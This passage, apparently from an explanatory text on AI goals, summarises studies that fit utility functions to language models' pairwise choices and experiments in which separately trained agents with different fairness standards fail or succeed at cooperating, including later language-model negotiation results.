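In the examples above, designers wrote the objectives. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) instead tried to infer utility functions from language models' choices. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred, drawing the pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving $5,000 or receiving a ceramic mug. They asked each question 20 times, reversing the order of the options half the time, and recorded how often the model chose each option.

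They then fitted a model in which each outcome's utility varies randomly around an average μ, with standard deviation σ. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For GPT-4o, the fitted utilities predicted 92% of choices that the fit had not used, compared with about 50% for a program that answered at random.

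The formula doesn't fix a scale, because multiplying every μ and σ by ten leaves each probability unchanged. One convention is to rescale the utilities to have a variance of 1 over the 500 outcomes, but the unit then depends on which outcomes are included.

Another convention sets the typical σ to 1, so a gap of one unit means that the model picks the higher-utility option about 76% of the time. If we used this unit to merge two models' goals, the model that chose more consistently would have larger utility differences and therefore more influence. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models are more decisive, so the rule would favour them. But consistent choices don't always reflect strong preferences. Someone can reliably choose the larger of two nearly identical slices of cake without caring much which they get.

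We can still compare whether two models rank outcomes the same way, and whether the mug falls closer to the $5,000 or to some third outcome on each model's scale. But we cannot tell from the fitted numbers alone whether one model's preference for the $5,000 is stronger than another's.

### Agents with different standards of fairness

Separately trained agents are more like rivals than two rewards inside one system are. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov et al., 2021) studies what happens when such agents both want to cooperate but follow different standards of a good outcome.

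In the simplest game, two players each choose B or S. If both choose B, the first gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose S, they get 2 each, and if they choose differently, they get nothing. B has the larger sum, while S is better for the worse-off player. Flipping a coin to decide whether both play B or both play S gives the players an expected 3 and 1.5, which maximizes the product of their gains, as in the Nash solution. If an agent that always plays B meets one that always plays S, both get nothing, though each follows a reasonable principle.

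This disagreement depends on treating the payoffs as comparable. If we give both players the same range, B is worth 1 to the first player and 0.5 to the second, and S is worth 0.5 to the first and 1 to the second. Both options then have the same total payoff and the same payoff for the worse-off player, so a fair coin is the obvious choice. Two agents that had agreed to equal ranges would have nothing to dispute, but one of them might refuse equal ranges for that reason.

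The more complex game takes place on a grid with coins. Players can collect some coins alone, while collecting the others takes both players and benefits one more than the other. Each agent aims for either the largest sum of payoffs or the largest sum after a penalty for inequality, and punishes a partner that seems to be cheating. Stastny and colleagues trained the agents separately, then paired them. A score of 1 means the pair did as well as possible by at least one of the two standards, and 0 means cooperation failed.

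| First player's standard | Second player's standard | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Sum | 0.82 |
| Inequality penalty | Inequality penalty | 0.95 |
| Sum | Inequality penalty | 0.12 |
| Inequality penalty | Sum | 0.92 |

Different standards ruined cooperation in one arrangement but not in the other. The outcome probably depends on which player the shared coins favour. If that player cares only about the sum, it may mistake the other's attempts to even the shares for cheating and punish them. If that player instead dislikes inequality, it has no reason to punish a partner that accepts the smaller share.

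Stastny and colleagues then trained agents that could switch to their partner's standard. In the worst pairing, the score rose from 0.12 to 0.69 when the second player could switch, and to 0.91 when the first could. But a flexible agent ends up following the standard of a partner that refuses to switch, so each side has a reason to refuse as well. The agents also knew each other's payoffs, which made the problem easier than it would be for rivals that might lie about them.

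No direct replication seems to have appeared, but later experiments with language models found related failures. In *From Chats to Markets* (2026), models negotiated over 160 tasks and usually reached a deal. Claude's agreements were close to Pareto optimal in 21.2% of cases and GPT-5.4's in 14.5%, but only about 8% of each model's agreements were also fair by the study's measure. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), agents asked for equal shares of a resource in 12.5% of rounds, and nearly half of those rounds had suboptimal outcomes. The agents' projects had different needs, so an unequal split could have been better for both, but the agents often split the resource equally without asking what the other needed.
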